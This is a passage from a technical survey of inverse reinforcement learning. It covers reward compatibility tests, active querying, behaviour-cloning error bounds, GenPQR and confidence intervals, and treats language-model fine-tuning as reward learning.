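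The definition extends to imperfect experts. If the expert's true shortfall lies between L and U, then C(r) is the distance from J*(r) − J_E(r) to the interval [L, U].

One weakness of C is that it depends on the scale of the reward. In the two-state world, with a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, the best policy earns a total of 2 and the deterministic expert earns 1, so C = 1. Reducing the reward in A to 0.1 reduces C to 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the smaller reward and reject the larger one, although both rank all policies identically. The zero reward always passes because its C is 0. The ratio J_E(r)/J*(r) is 0.5 for both of the original rewards, but it changes if a constant is added. Adding 1 to the smaller reward gives 1.1 in A and 1 in B, which raises the ratio to 0.95. Lazzati and colleagues consider neither measure perfect and prefer the difference, C, partly because it is easier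 to analyse.

### Judging a candidate from data

In practice, the learner must estimate both terms of C(r). Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, does so for MDPs that last H steps, without discounting, and for rewards between −1 and 1:

1. Explore the environment with a reward-free exploration algorithm, which gathers enough transitions to plan well for any reward that might come up later.
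2. Given a candidate r, add up its rewards along each of the expert's recorded trajectories. The average total is the estimate of J_E(r).
3. Plan for r using the exploration data. The value of the best plan is the estimate of J*(r).
4. Output "true" if the difference between the estimates is at most a cut-off η.

The exploration step ignores the demonstrations, and the same data can serve for every later candidate.

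If both estimates are within ε/2 of the truth, the estimated shortfall is within ε. The user can then choose which mistakes to avoid by adjusting the cut-off. Suppose Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. A cut-off of 0.12 accepts every reward that should pass, but may also accept some whose true shortfall is as high as 0.14. A cut-off of 0.08 accepts no reward that should fail, but may reject some that should pass, if their true shortfall is above 0.06.

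CATY-IRL is a classifier only in the sense that it sorts inputs into two classes, since it is not trained on labelled rewards. Its guarantee links it to the theory of supervised learning, because the estimates have to be accurate for all candidate rewards at once, much as a training error has to be accurate for all the decision rules a learner might choose.

### How much data the test needs

Let S be the number of states and K the number of actions. In a linear MDP, the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in d known features of the state and action. The table shows how much data is enough for accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

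| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP, all bounded rewards | (H³SK/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H³SK/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) |
| Finite MDP, short list of N rewards | (H²/ε²) log(N/δ) | (H³SKN/ε²) log(N/δ) |
| Linear MDP | (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) |

The bounds on the number of expert trajectories come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an average of bounded numbers is likely to differ from its mean. For a single reward, it gives the factor H²/ε². To cover all rewards, Lazzati and colleagues note that the error in J_E(r) is linear in r, so it is largest for some reward whose entries are all −1 or 1. Rewards may differ from step to step, so there are 2^(HSK) such rewards. Making the bound hold for all of them at once multiplies the number of trajectories by roughly the log of 2^(HSK), which gives the factor HSK. In a linear MDP,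 the reward has only Hd parameters, so the bound no longer depends on S.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves a matching lower bound on exploration in finite MDPs with an optimal expert, so no algorithm that classifies all bounded rewards can improve on the bound in the first row by more than logarithmic factors. Neither paper includes experiments.

Learning the feasible set itself is much harder. Lazzati and colleagues prove that it can take at least S queries about the expert's policy, even in a linear MDP. In their proof, the expert makes one decision, in one of S states. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the reward for the first action is the same number θ in every state. Every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible if the expert always chooses the first action, but only θ = 0 is feasible if it chooses the second in even one state. A learner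 that has left one state unchecked cannot tell which set is right.

The exception barely affects the graded test. If all S states are equally likely and θ = 1, an expert with one exceptional state falls short by only 1/S. With a million states, missing the exception changes C by a millionth, but it changes the feasible set from an interval to a single point. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing the expert's policy. If the learner knows the policy in every state, the exploration bound for linear MDPs in the table is enough to learn the feasible set as well.

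The graded test is also harder to apply when the learner cannot explore, because recordings that never include some action cannot show where it leads, and J*(r) may depend on that. Lazzati and colleagues' offline algorithm therefore classifies each reward twice, once by the smallest shortfall consistent with the recorded transitions and once by the largest. If the only recordings come from a deterministic expert, the largest shortfall is zero only for rewards that give the expert's action at least as much as any other in every state the expert visits. These rewards explain each action by what it yields immediately, and a reward that explains it by its later consequences can pass on the largest shortfall only if Δ is positive. The offline bounds also depend on how rarely the recordings visit their least common state-action pair, so they do not extend to large state spaces.

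### Choosing which states to ask about

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) starts with a finite list of candidate rewards and treats each one as a classification hypothesis that labels every state with the optimal action under that reward. The learner chooses which states to ask the expert about, and the expert usually gives the correct label.

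The GBS-IRL algorithm gives each candidate reward a weight. When the expert names an action in some state, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's weight by a large factor, such as 0.9, if the candidate is consistent with that action, and by a small one, such as 0.1, if it isn't. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. To choose the next question, it adds up the weight behind each action in each state and picks the state where the highest total is smallest. The expert's answer there is likely to eliminate a large share of the remaining weight, as in a binary search.

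This rule has one exception. Suppose two groups of states have different leading actions, each with more support than the leading action in the least certain state, but only one candidate labels the two groups differently. If both actions have strong support, that candidate must have a lot of weight. The algorithm then queries one of the two groups at random to test the candidate.

In the two-state world, if rewards depend only on the state and ties are excluded, only two labellings are possible, "go to B" and "go to A". If they start with equal weights, the answer "move" in A raises the weight of "go to B" to 0.9. A second answer in its favour, from either state, raises it to 0.988. If rewards can also depend on the action, all four labellings are possible, and an answer about A gives no information about B.

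Melo and Lopes prove that GBS-IRL finds the correct labelling with probability at least 1 − δ after

(1/λ) log(N/δ)

questions, where N is the number of candidates and λ depends on the expert's error rate and on how well the states separate the candidates. Doubling the number of candidates thus adds only a fixed number of questions. The proof requires each candidate to have a single optimal action in every state. It also requires a chain between any two groups of states in which neighbouring groups differ under only one candidate. Nothing in the theorem is specific to IRL, and it applies to any multi-class problem that meets its conditions.

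The logarithm helps only if the list of candidates is restricted. A sufficiently rich class of rewards can produce all K^S deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is S log K. Melo and Lopes warn that the learner must then sample every state sufficiently, and that choosing which questions to ask has negligible benefit.

In the GBS-IRL experiments, the list contained the true reward and 499 random ones, and the expert erred 10 percent of the time. GBS-IRL needed about 10 questions to identify the correct labelling in a driving task with 16,875 states. It needed about 20 in a maze with 900 states, perhaps because the maze's reward was sparse and similarly sparse candidates lead to similar policies. These results show that the number of states matters little when the list is short and contains the true reward. They do not test the theorem directly, because some states in the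 tasks had several optimal actions.

GBS-IRL has the same weakness as the hard test. Both r₁ and r₂ label the expert's only decision "cake", so Melo and Lopes would treat them as duplicates and keep only one. Even a successful search identifies only a labelling, which many rewards may share.

### Which reward to optimise

CATY-IRL does not supply a reward for an agent to optimise. With Δ = 0.1 it accepts r₃, and an agent that optimised r₃ would choose the soup, which the expert may hate. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that a stricter test would not solve it. A reward in the feasible set can have optimal policies besides the expert's, and these may do badly under the true reward. Even if the expert's policy is the only optimal one, planners usually stop at a nearly optimal policy, which could also do badly.

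They also prove that no algorithm can always find a reward that values every policy approximately correctly, even if it knows the transitions and the expert's policy exactly. Some policy may visit only states that the expert never visits. Among the rewards that fit the expert, one may give this policy a total of 0 and another a total of H. The value that the algorithm's reward assigns to the policy must then be wrong by at least H/2 in one of the two cases.

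Lazzati and colleagues respond that this limit is inherent to IRL and that only further information about the reward can overcome it. The threshold test can easily use such information. For example, given demonstrations from several environments, it can accept a reward only if the expert's largest shortfall across those environments is small.

Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on its shortfall. Suppose a second person with the same tastes chooses the cake, and both people are known to fall short by at most 0.1. This rules out r₃, under which the cake is worthless, and leaves only r₁ of the three candidates. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of accepted rewards but never enlarge it. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low average limit, the truly optimal policy is also nearly optimal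 under every remaining reward. This guarantee requires the stated limits to be correct. No number of demonstrators can rule out a constant reward.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, a later paper that shares two authors with *Reward Compatibility*, proposes a way to choose a single reward without more information. It recommends the policy that does best on average over the feasible set. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so this is the optimal policy for the average reward. The feasible set is unbounded, so the average must be taken over a bounded part of it. Keeping only rewards between −1 and 1 would favour some policies, because they are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. The paper instead limits the optimal values and the gaps between actions' values so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal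 share of the rewards.

For a deterministic expert, the average reward in the states the expert visits is then, up to rescaling, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. For a maximum-entropy expert that visits every state, it is the log-policy reward. An action classifier provides both rewards without averaging. When the effect of every movement action was reversed in the paper's simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, the agent that optimised the average reward still tended to repeat the expert's actions, as it would in the rewired two-state world.

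## Large and continuous spaces, approximate functions and finite data

Most of the examples so far use small tables, exact probabilities and known transitions. For a self-driving car, the states are camera images, the actions are steering angles, a neural network replaces the table, and the number of recordings is limited. This raises three separate questions: whether the identities between classifiers and rewards still hold, whether the chosen functions can represent the policy and the Q-function, and how an error in the classifier affects the policy or the reward.

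### When sums become integrals

The identities hold almost unchanged in continuous spaces. With continuous actions, a policy gives each action a density p(a|s) instead of a probability, and the log of a sum of exponentials becomes the log of an integral. A density integrates to 1, so the reward log p(a|s) still makes the soft value of every state zero, and p is soft-optimal for that reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove their equivalence between maximum likelihood and min-max IRL for Borel spaces, which include finite sets, intervals and spaces of real vectors.

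*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the normalisation theorem and GenPQR to continuous actions. Classification becomes conditional density estimation, in which the learner fits log p(a|s) instead of the log-probabilities of a finite list of labels. The average over actions in each regression target becomes an integral, which the program can approximate by sampling actions from m.

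A density depends on how the analyst measures actions. If an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 with density 0.5 + a, its log-policy reward rises from −0.69 at a = 0 to 0.41 at a = 1. If the analyst instead describes the same action by b = (a + a²)/2, which also runs from 0 to 1, the density of b is 1 everywhere and the log-policy reward is zero for every action. The analyst's reference measure determines what counts as choosing uniformly, so it is an assumption about how an agent without preferences would act.

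Both papers require a finite reference measure, and the normalisation theorem also requires a bounded log-density. These requirements exclude a Gaussian policy on an unbounded line, whose log-density falls without limit, and a deterministic controller, which has no density. The economists' single reference action also fails when actions vary continuously, because changing a density at one point leaves behaviour the same. Behaviour therefore cannot determine the reward of one exact steering angle, and the designer has to fix the average reward over a range of angles instead.

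### What the functions can represent

An identity can hold exactly for functions that the chosen network cannot represent. In GenPQR, the regression has to fit the targets log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ m(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′). For the random expert in the two-state world, with g = 0, a regression whose only input is the next state can fit the last term, which depends only on that state, but not the log-probabilities. Two different actions lead to A, "stay" in A with log-probability −1.61 and "move" in B with −2.30. The regression must give both the same value, so it misses at least one target by at least 0.35, however much data the learner has.

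The inherent Bellman error of a function class is the largest distance between the exact Bellman update of a function in the class and that update's closest approximation in the class. Enlarging the class does not always reduce this error, because the class must also approximate the updates of the added functions.

The inherent Bellman error appears in GenPQR's error bound. The bound does not cover the harm from a wrong model of the expert.

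The choice of class also affects whether to learn a reward or a policy. If computation is no obstacle, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend IRL when the expert's reward has few parameters but its policy is hard to parametrise. They recommend cloning when the log-policy is linear in a few features and no candidate reward produces that policy. When transitions are deterministic and the class contains the expert, both methods have an error of order d/n with d features and n trajectories.

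### From classification error to lost reward

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), bound how much reward a clone loses because of its classification errors. They train one classifier for each of H time steps. The set of actions is finite, but the set of states need not be, and the expert may randomise. If the classifier at every step disagrees with the expert's choice with probability at most ε, the clone's expected total reward is at most 2√ε H²R below the expert's, where R is the largest reward in one step and rewards are nonnegative.

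The square root comes from stochastic experts. The clone always picks the same action in a given state, while the expert may pick that action only most of the time. For a threshold η, a state is good if the expert takes the clone's action there with probability at least 1 − η, and bad otherwise. The classifier errs with probability above η in each bad state, so at most a fraction ε/η of the expert's states are bad.

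An intermediate policy copies the expert in good states and the clone in bad ones. Over H steps, the expert reaches a bad state with probability at most Hε/η, and a trajectory is worth at most HR, so the intermediate policy loses at most (ε/η)H²R. By similar reasoning, replacing it with the clone loses at most another ηH²R. Setting η = √ε minimizes the sum. If the expert is deterministic, only the first comparison is needed, without the threshold, and the loss is at most εH²R.

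Syed and Schapire prove a second bound, 4εH³R + Δ, for an expert whose value is within Δ of the optimum. Halving the error rate ε halves the first term, whereas halving the general bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. If an optimal expert tosses a coin between two optimal actions in every state, any deterministic clone has an error rate of at least one half, but a clone that always picks one of the two is still optimal.

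For an optimal expert, the second bound is smaller whenever either bound is informative. The two are equal at ε = 1/(4H²), where both equal HR, the most any policy could lose. With only ten steps, this value of ε is an error rate of 0.25 percent.

The general bound is quadratic in H because covariate shift lets errors compound, as is the bound by Piot and colleagues for discounted cloning, which has 1/(1 − γ) in place of H. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite examples in which losses grow with the square of the horizon. In one, a classifier learns to predict each symbol of a sequence from the correct previous symbol, but at test time it has to use its own previous output. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 symbols, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if it always saw the correct previous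 symbol, but their formula gives about 4.7 when it uses its own outputs. This can happen when there are only two possible symbols and each depends on the one before, because one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip corrects it.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), repeatedly runs the learner, has the expert label each state it reaches with the right action, and retrains the learner on all the labels so far. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in its own states, and one wrong action reduces the total reward by at most u if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most uHε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the shortfall grows only linearly with H. If some mistakes are irreparable, u can be as large as H and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs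 an expert who can label new states during training, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that recordings alone can avoid the quadratic growth. Let B be the largest possible total reward of a trajectory, and let Π be a finite class of policies that contains the expert. For a deterministic expert, cloning with the log-loss loses at most about B log|Π|/n, whatever the horizon H, compared with BH log|Π|/n in the older analysis.

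The argument is short if every policy in Π is deterministic. The log-loss is infinite for a policy that disagrees with any recorded action, so training keeps only policies that agree with every recording. A policy that departs from the expert on a fraction q of trajectories agrees with all n recordings with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that training keeps therefore has q at most log(|Π|/δ)/n. Such a policy earns the same reward as the expert on the remaining trajectories, so its expected reward is at most qB lower than the expert's. With a million policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, this shortfall is at most 1.7 percent of B, whether the trajectories have 10 steps or 10,000. The older analysis added a possible shortfall of B for every wrong step, although the total for a trajectory cannot exceed B.

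The loss can still depend on the horizon H through B or the size of Π. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, then B = H and the loss grows linearly with H. If each step also has a separate policy, log|Π| is a sum of H terms and the growth is quadratic again. Foster and colleagues also prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable with random experts, though the growth is linear under a condition similar to a small u. Without further assumptions on the policy class, asking the expert for more labels does not improve on these rates.

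In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised loss stayed level or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Their main guarantees require a policy class that contains the expert, but the older reductions apply whatever the classifier's error rate, even when more data cannot remove part of that error.

### GenPQR's error bound

A small loss of reward does not imply an accurate estimate of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the root-mean-square error of GenPQR's normalised reward, averaged over the expert's own state-action pairs. In slightly simplified form, the bound is

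√C_m × [ √C γᴷD + κ(ε_B + ρ_Q) + 2κ√(2/p_min) ρ_π ], where κ = 1 + γ√C/(1 − γ).

| Symbol | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| γᴷD | Error left from the starting guess, which was off by at most D, after K regressions | More rounds |
| ε_B | Inherent Bellman error | A better-suited function class |
| ρ_Q | Error of each regression because data are finite | More transitions |
| ρ_π | Square root of the average KL divergence of the expert's policy from the classifier's | More data or a better classifier |
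| p_min | Smallest probability that either policy gives any action | (a larger value helps) |
| C_m | Largest ratio m(a\|s)/π(a\|s) | An m that favours the expert's usual actions |
| C | C_m times two similar ratios for states | Data from the states that m would visit |

One of the two state ratios compares the long-run state frequencies under m with the state frequencies in the data. The other compares the frequencies of next states in the data with the long-run frequencies under m. For the random expert's long-run data and a uniform m, C_m is 5 and C is 40. With γ = 0.5, the bound then multiplies the regression error by about 16. If m is the expert's own policy, both constants are 1 and the multiplier is 2.

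The last term grows as the expert becomes nearly deterministic, because the reward depends on the logs of the action probabilities. An estimate of 0.002 for a true probability of 0.001 is off by 0.001, but its log is off by 0.69. To derive the factor √(2/p_min), let x be the error in the log-probability. The KL divergence is the average of eˣ − 1 − x under the expert's distribution. The expression being averaged is at least p_min x²/2, since its second derivative, eˣ, is at least p_min. The root-mean-square error in the logs is therefore at most √(2/p_min) times the square root of the divergence.

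That factor is 4.5 when p_min is 0.1 and 45 when it is 0.001. Since ρ_π typically shrinks as 1/√n, keeping this term constant takes a hundred times as much data. C_m also rises if m puts weight on the rare actions. A deterministic expert is easier to imitate than a random one under the bounds above, but its choices contain little information about how much worse the rejected actions are.

### GenPQR's experiments

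The experiments use simulated softmax experts in five-dimensional continuous state spaces, with γ = 0.9 and a reference action whose true reward is zero. Every result is a mean over 100 random seeds. In the first comparison, with five actions, GenPQR and DeepPQR start from the same policy estimate from AIRL. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward.

| Trajectories | Share of reference actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
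|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest in the first row, where the reference action is rare and data are few, so DeepPQR had only 311 transitions from which to learn its reference Q-value. The same effect appeared when the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 with 2,500 trajectories. Occurrences of the reference action fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

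Another comparison, with 1,000 trajectories, varied the two stages separately. With AIRL's policy and neural networks for the regressions, GenPQR's error was 0.63. Replacing AIRL's policy with a behaviour clone lowered the error to 0.37, although the held-out log-loss improved only from 1.608 to 1.546. Keeping the clone but using boosted trees for the regressions raised the error to 1.07. The raw log-policy reward had an error of 3.40, mostly because it ignores the normalisation.

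The last experiment sets the normalisation from separate outcome data, as in the hospital records example. It uses 20 actions and 2,500 trajectories of behaviour. With 100 outcome trajectories, the error was 0.452, no better than the 0.443 that GenPQR achieved with the reference action alone. With 5,000 outcome trajectories, the error fell to 0.210, compared with 2.253 for DeepPQR. Supplying the exact policy and averages would have reduced the error to 0.097, so more than half of the remaining error came from estimating them.

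In all these tests, the experts follow the softmax model and the normalisation holds. The simulated policies are also not nearly deterministic, so the experiments do not test the case where the bound is weakest.

### The 1/n rate for linear rewards

The squared error in GenPQR's bound falls at best as 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the same rate for min-max IRL with rewards θ·φ(s,a) that are linear in d known features, and show that no method can improve on it. Earlier results gave a rate of 1/√n for the excess loss, or required the data to cover all states.

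They measure the error in the weights by

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ*),

where θ* is the best weight vector in the class and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. This measure counts an error according to how much it changes the soft-optimal behaviour. The theorem assumes that every change in θ changes behaviour. Separate indicators for A and B would violate this, because adding the same amount to both weights has no effect, but a single indicator for B would not.

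Given enough trajectories, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order d* log(1/δ)/n plus a term that shrinks as 1/n², where d* is the effective dimension. If transitions are deterministic and the expert follows a reward in the class, d* equals βd, where β is the weight on entropy. The KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's approaches the lowest value attainable in the class at the same rate. Neither the error bound nor the KL result requires the class to contain the expert's reward.

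The lower bound applies when transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some θ. Even if the learner knows θ to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, for every estimator there is some θ in that neighbourhood for which the error is at least a constant times βd/n with probability at least one half. The upper bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions, d* can exceed βd and the bounds need not match.

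The weighted error does not show how hard it is to estimate the reward of a nearly deterministic expert. Suppose there is one decision, between an action with reward θ and another with reward zero, and β = 1. Then M = q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the first action. For large n, the weighted error averages about 1/n for any θ, so the ordinary squared error is about 1/(nq(1 − q)). This is about 4/n for θ = 0 and 150/n for θ = 5. A reward error that matters little in the expert's environment may also matter a lot in another, so the 1/n rate alone does not ensure that the reward transfers.

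### Confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward

An analyst cannot judge how far to trust a particular estimate from an error bound with unknown constants. In work first posted in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals without assuming a parametric reward, both for comparisons under the log-policy reward and for quantities that need a normalised reward.

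The obvious estimator inserts a learned policy and Q-function into the formula for the value. Flexible learners smooth their estimates, which biases the result. The remedy adds a correction with two parts:

- The first part averages the Bellman errors log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a) over the recorded transitions. It weights each one by how often the policy under evaluation would visit that state-action pair, relative to the data.
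- The second part is needed because the reward is hidden. It averages the ratio of the evaluated policy's action probability to π̂(a|s), minus 1, with a similar weight for each state. If π̂ is exact, the ratio averages 1 over the expert's actions, so any departure reveals an error in the estimated log-policy.

With the correction, errors in the separate estimates matter mainly through their products. The error in the log-policy must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and the relevant products faster than n^(−1/2). The corrected estimate is then approximately normal, with a standard error proportional to 1/√n and the smallest variance a regular estimator can have in this setting. The theory also assumes finitely many actions, a positive lower bound on their probabilities, a known discount factor and separate data for fitting and evaluation.

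In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that re-optimises. The nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 97.0 and 94.3 percent of 300 repetitions, respectively. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage fell to 93.7 and 90.0 percent.

One application uses 731 episodes of illness among employed people, who decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With γ = 0.90, barring visits for the first three days would reduce the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225 (interval 0.198 to 0.251). The estimated value of the policy rises by 0.383, but this value omits the entropy bonus. With the bonus included, an agent cannot gain from having fewer choices, so the rise does not mean that patients benefit from losing an option.

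The intervals account for sampling error but not for a wrong assumption about γ. Changing γ from 0.90 to 0.99 hardly affects the reduction in visits, which becomes 0.232. However, the normalised reward for missing work without seeing a doctor, at the start of an illness, rises from 0.18 to 0.86. The interval at γ = 0.90 is −0.08 to 0.43, which excludes 0.86.

### Learning from many experts at once

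One expert seldom visits every state, but several experts together may. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (October 2026) study N agents with different rewards in the same environment. They assume that each agent's scores, relative to a reference action, are a weighted sum of k score tables shared by all agents.

Suppose k = 1, and one agent behaves like the random expert, with log-odds of log 4 for moving in A and log 9 for staying in B. A second agent, recorded only in B, stays there with probability 0.75, so its log-odds are log 3, half of the first agent's. Its log-odds in A must then be half of log 4, or log 2, so it would move in A with probability 2/3. With larger k, the agents recorded in each state must together cover all k directions in which preferences vary.

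The method trains one classifier for all agents with the log-loss and a penalty that favours few shared tables. Once the normalisation is fixed, the reward is an affine function of the log-policy, so the program can convert the k shared tables into rewards and combine them for each agent. This shortcut uses scores instead of log-probabilities, so it omits a term that depends on each agent's normalising constant, but Tran and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy in a direct comparison.

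For the exact conversion, errors in the scores and the value lost by planning in a new environment provably scale roughly as √(k/n) and inversely with a coverage constant. That constant can be positive even if some agents never visit some states. This result covers only finite tables with known transitions, and every agent's reward must satisfy the same known normalisation.

The pooled method was tested on navigation, highway driving and a simulated recommender system. With 128 agents and 500 decisions per agent, its estimated rewards had correlations of 0.53, 0.88 and 0.78 respectively with the true rewards in states the agent had not visited. Running GenPQR separately for each agent gave correlations of 0.39, 0.74 and 0.18, and took about 4 to 13 times as long. In the recommender, the return of separately trained GenPQR fell by 17.6 percentage points for every 10-percentage-point increase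 in the share of time spent in states outside the agent's own data, while the pooled method's return did not fall significantly.

Another test supports the condition on directions. Deleting data from the agents most informative about one direction increased the error mainly in that direction, compared with deleting the same number of observations from other agents. All these environments are synthetic, so it is still unknown whether real preferences have so few shared dimensions.

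### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | States | Actions | Expert's policy | Function class | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire: reward lost by a clone | Any number | Finite | Any; second bound useful if nearly optimal | Classifiers with error at most ε at every step | Expert trajectories |
| Ross and colleagues: extra cost under DAgger | General | Discrete or continuous | Able to recover from a mistake at cost u | Some policy has low error on the states the learners visit | Expert labels in the learner's states |
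| Foster and colleagues: reward lost without a factor H | General | General | Deterministic | Finite, contains the expert, shared across steps | Complete expert trajectories |
| GenPQR: error in the normalised reward | Finite or continuous | Finite | Softmax, all probabilities at least p_min | Bounded, nearly closed under the Bellman update | Transitions that cover m |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour: error in θ | Borel space | Borel space | Any for the upper bound; soft-optimal for the lower | Rewards linear in d features | Independent trajectories and a known MDP |
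| van der Laan and colleagues: confidence intervals | Finite or continuous | Finite | Softmax, probabilities bounded away from zero | Flexible, with fast enough convergence | Independent trajectories that cover the evaluated policy |
| Tran and colleagues: rewards of many agents | Finite | Finite | Softmax for every agent | Scores built from k shared tables | Pooled choices that cover all k directions, and known transitions |

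## Supervised fine-tuning of language models as reward learning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In this decision problem, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token appended. There are far too many states for a table, but the transitions are simple. An episode ends when the model writes a special end token or reaches a limit of H tokens. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as an MDP that lacks only a reward, since text has no built-in score like the result of a game.

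Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained to predict large amounts of text and trains it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. At each position in an answer, the model reads the correct text up to that point and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Training minimises the log-loss of the demonstrated token, so supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning with the vocabulary as the set of labels.

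Two different texts never lead to the same state, so the states form a tree, and a reward r(s,a) can depend on everything written so far. The transitions cannot be changed the way they can in the two-state world, because appending a token always has the same effect. Transitions become uncertain only when a user or a program replies in the middle of an episode.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Adversarial methods train a reward and a policy against each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single Q-function instead. Its softmax is the policy, and the soft inverse Bellman operator gives the reward,

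r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,·).

With a squared penalty on rewards, the method maximises

J(Q) = E[r_Q(s,a) − λ r_Q(s,a)²] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where the first average runs over the expert's state-action pairs, with later steps discounted, s₀ is the starting state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from the penalty, this is min-max IRL with the search over policies already solved by the softmax.

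With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99. Garg and colleagues caution that the rewards depend on the transitions, so they do not transfer easily to other environments.

If the only data are the expert's own transitions, the objective simplifies to

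E[log π_Q(a|s)] − λ E[r_Q(s,a)²],

where π_Q is the softmax of Q. This is a log-loss classifier with a penalty on the implied reward, much like RCAL, which combines a hinge loss with an absolute penalty. Setting λ to zero leaves plain behaviour cloning.

### Where the value terms cancel

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, work out this special case for language models. They set γ = 1 and drop the penalty, so the objective for one demonstration is

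Σ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀).

Because log π_Q(aₜ|sₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ), each term of the sum equals log π_Q(aₜ|sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). The intermediate values cancel when the terms are added, leaving Σ log π_Q(aₜ|sₜ) + V(s₀) − V(s_H). The last term of the objective cancels V(s₀), and V(s_H) is zero because nothing follows a finished answer. The objective therefore equals Σ log π_Q(aₜ|sₜ), which is what fine-tuning maximises.

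The values cancel on every demonstration because the value subtracted at one step is that of the state where the next step starts. If transitions were random, the luck term in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence theorem would remain. A discount γ below 1 matters less because the values still cancel, but it weights the log-loss of token t by γᵗ, whereas fine-tuning weights all tokens equally.

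Dropping the penalty creates a larger problem, because the objective then depends on Q only through the token probabilities. Fine-tuning therefore determines how the total rewards of two answers to the same prompt compare, but not how each total divides among the tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens and the model chooses each from two options. At the first step, the demonstrated token has a logit of 2 and the other option has a logit of 1. At the second step, the logits are 1 and 0. The values are V(s₀) = 2.31 and V(s₁) = 1.31, so the rewards are 0.69 and 1. Adding 5 to both logits at the second step changes no probability, but it changes the rewards to −4.31 and 6, which still total 1.69.

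*LC-ERD* (2026) concludes that a language model's logits "are inherently the soft Q-functions" and imply a reward for the logical consistency of the data. The derivation supports only the weaker claim that the logits are one of infinitely many solutions. The logits reflect whatever regularities the data contain, whether or not those regularities are logical.

Li, Vu and colleagues also argue that the reward is at least as stable as the policy. Their theorem bounds the error in the reward by the policy's error divided by the strength of the penalty, so it does not apply to fine-tuning, which has no penalty. The proof also assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the solution. Under a squared penalty, this assumption means that only a reward of zero meets the proof's conditions.

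### Rewards relative to an earlier checkpoint

The obvious reward to extract from a fine-tuned model is log π_SFT(a|s), the log-probability it gives each token. This differs from the reward implied by the logits only by a shaping term. But log-probabilities are never positive, so an additional token can never raise the total. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 10-token answer gets −5 and a 100-token answer gets −50. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore tend to stop early.

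Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a baseline, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s).

A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.7 to 0.4 gets −0.56. Tokens that have the same probability under both models get zero, even if that probability is low. The new reward's average over tokens sampled from the fine-tuned model is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. This removes the reason to stop early and, if anything, slightly favours longer answers.

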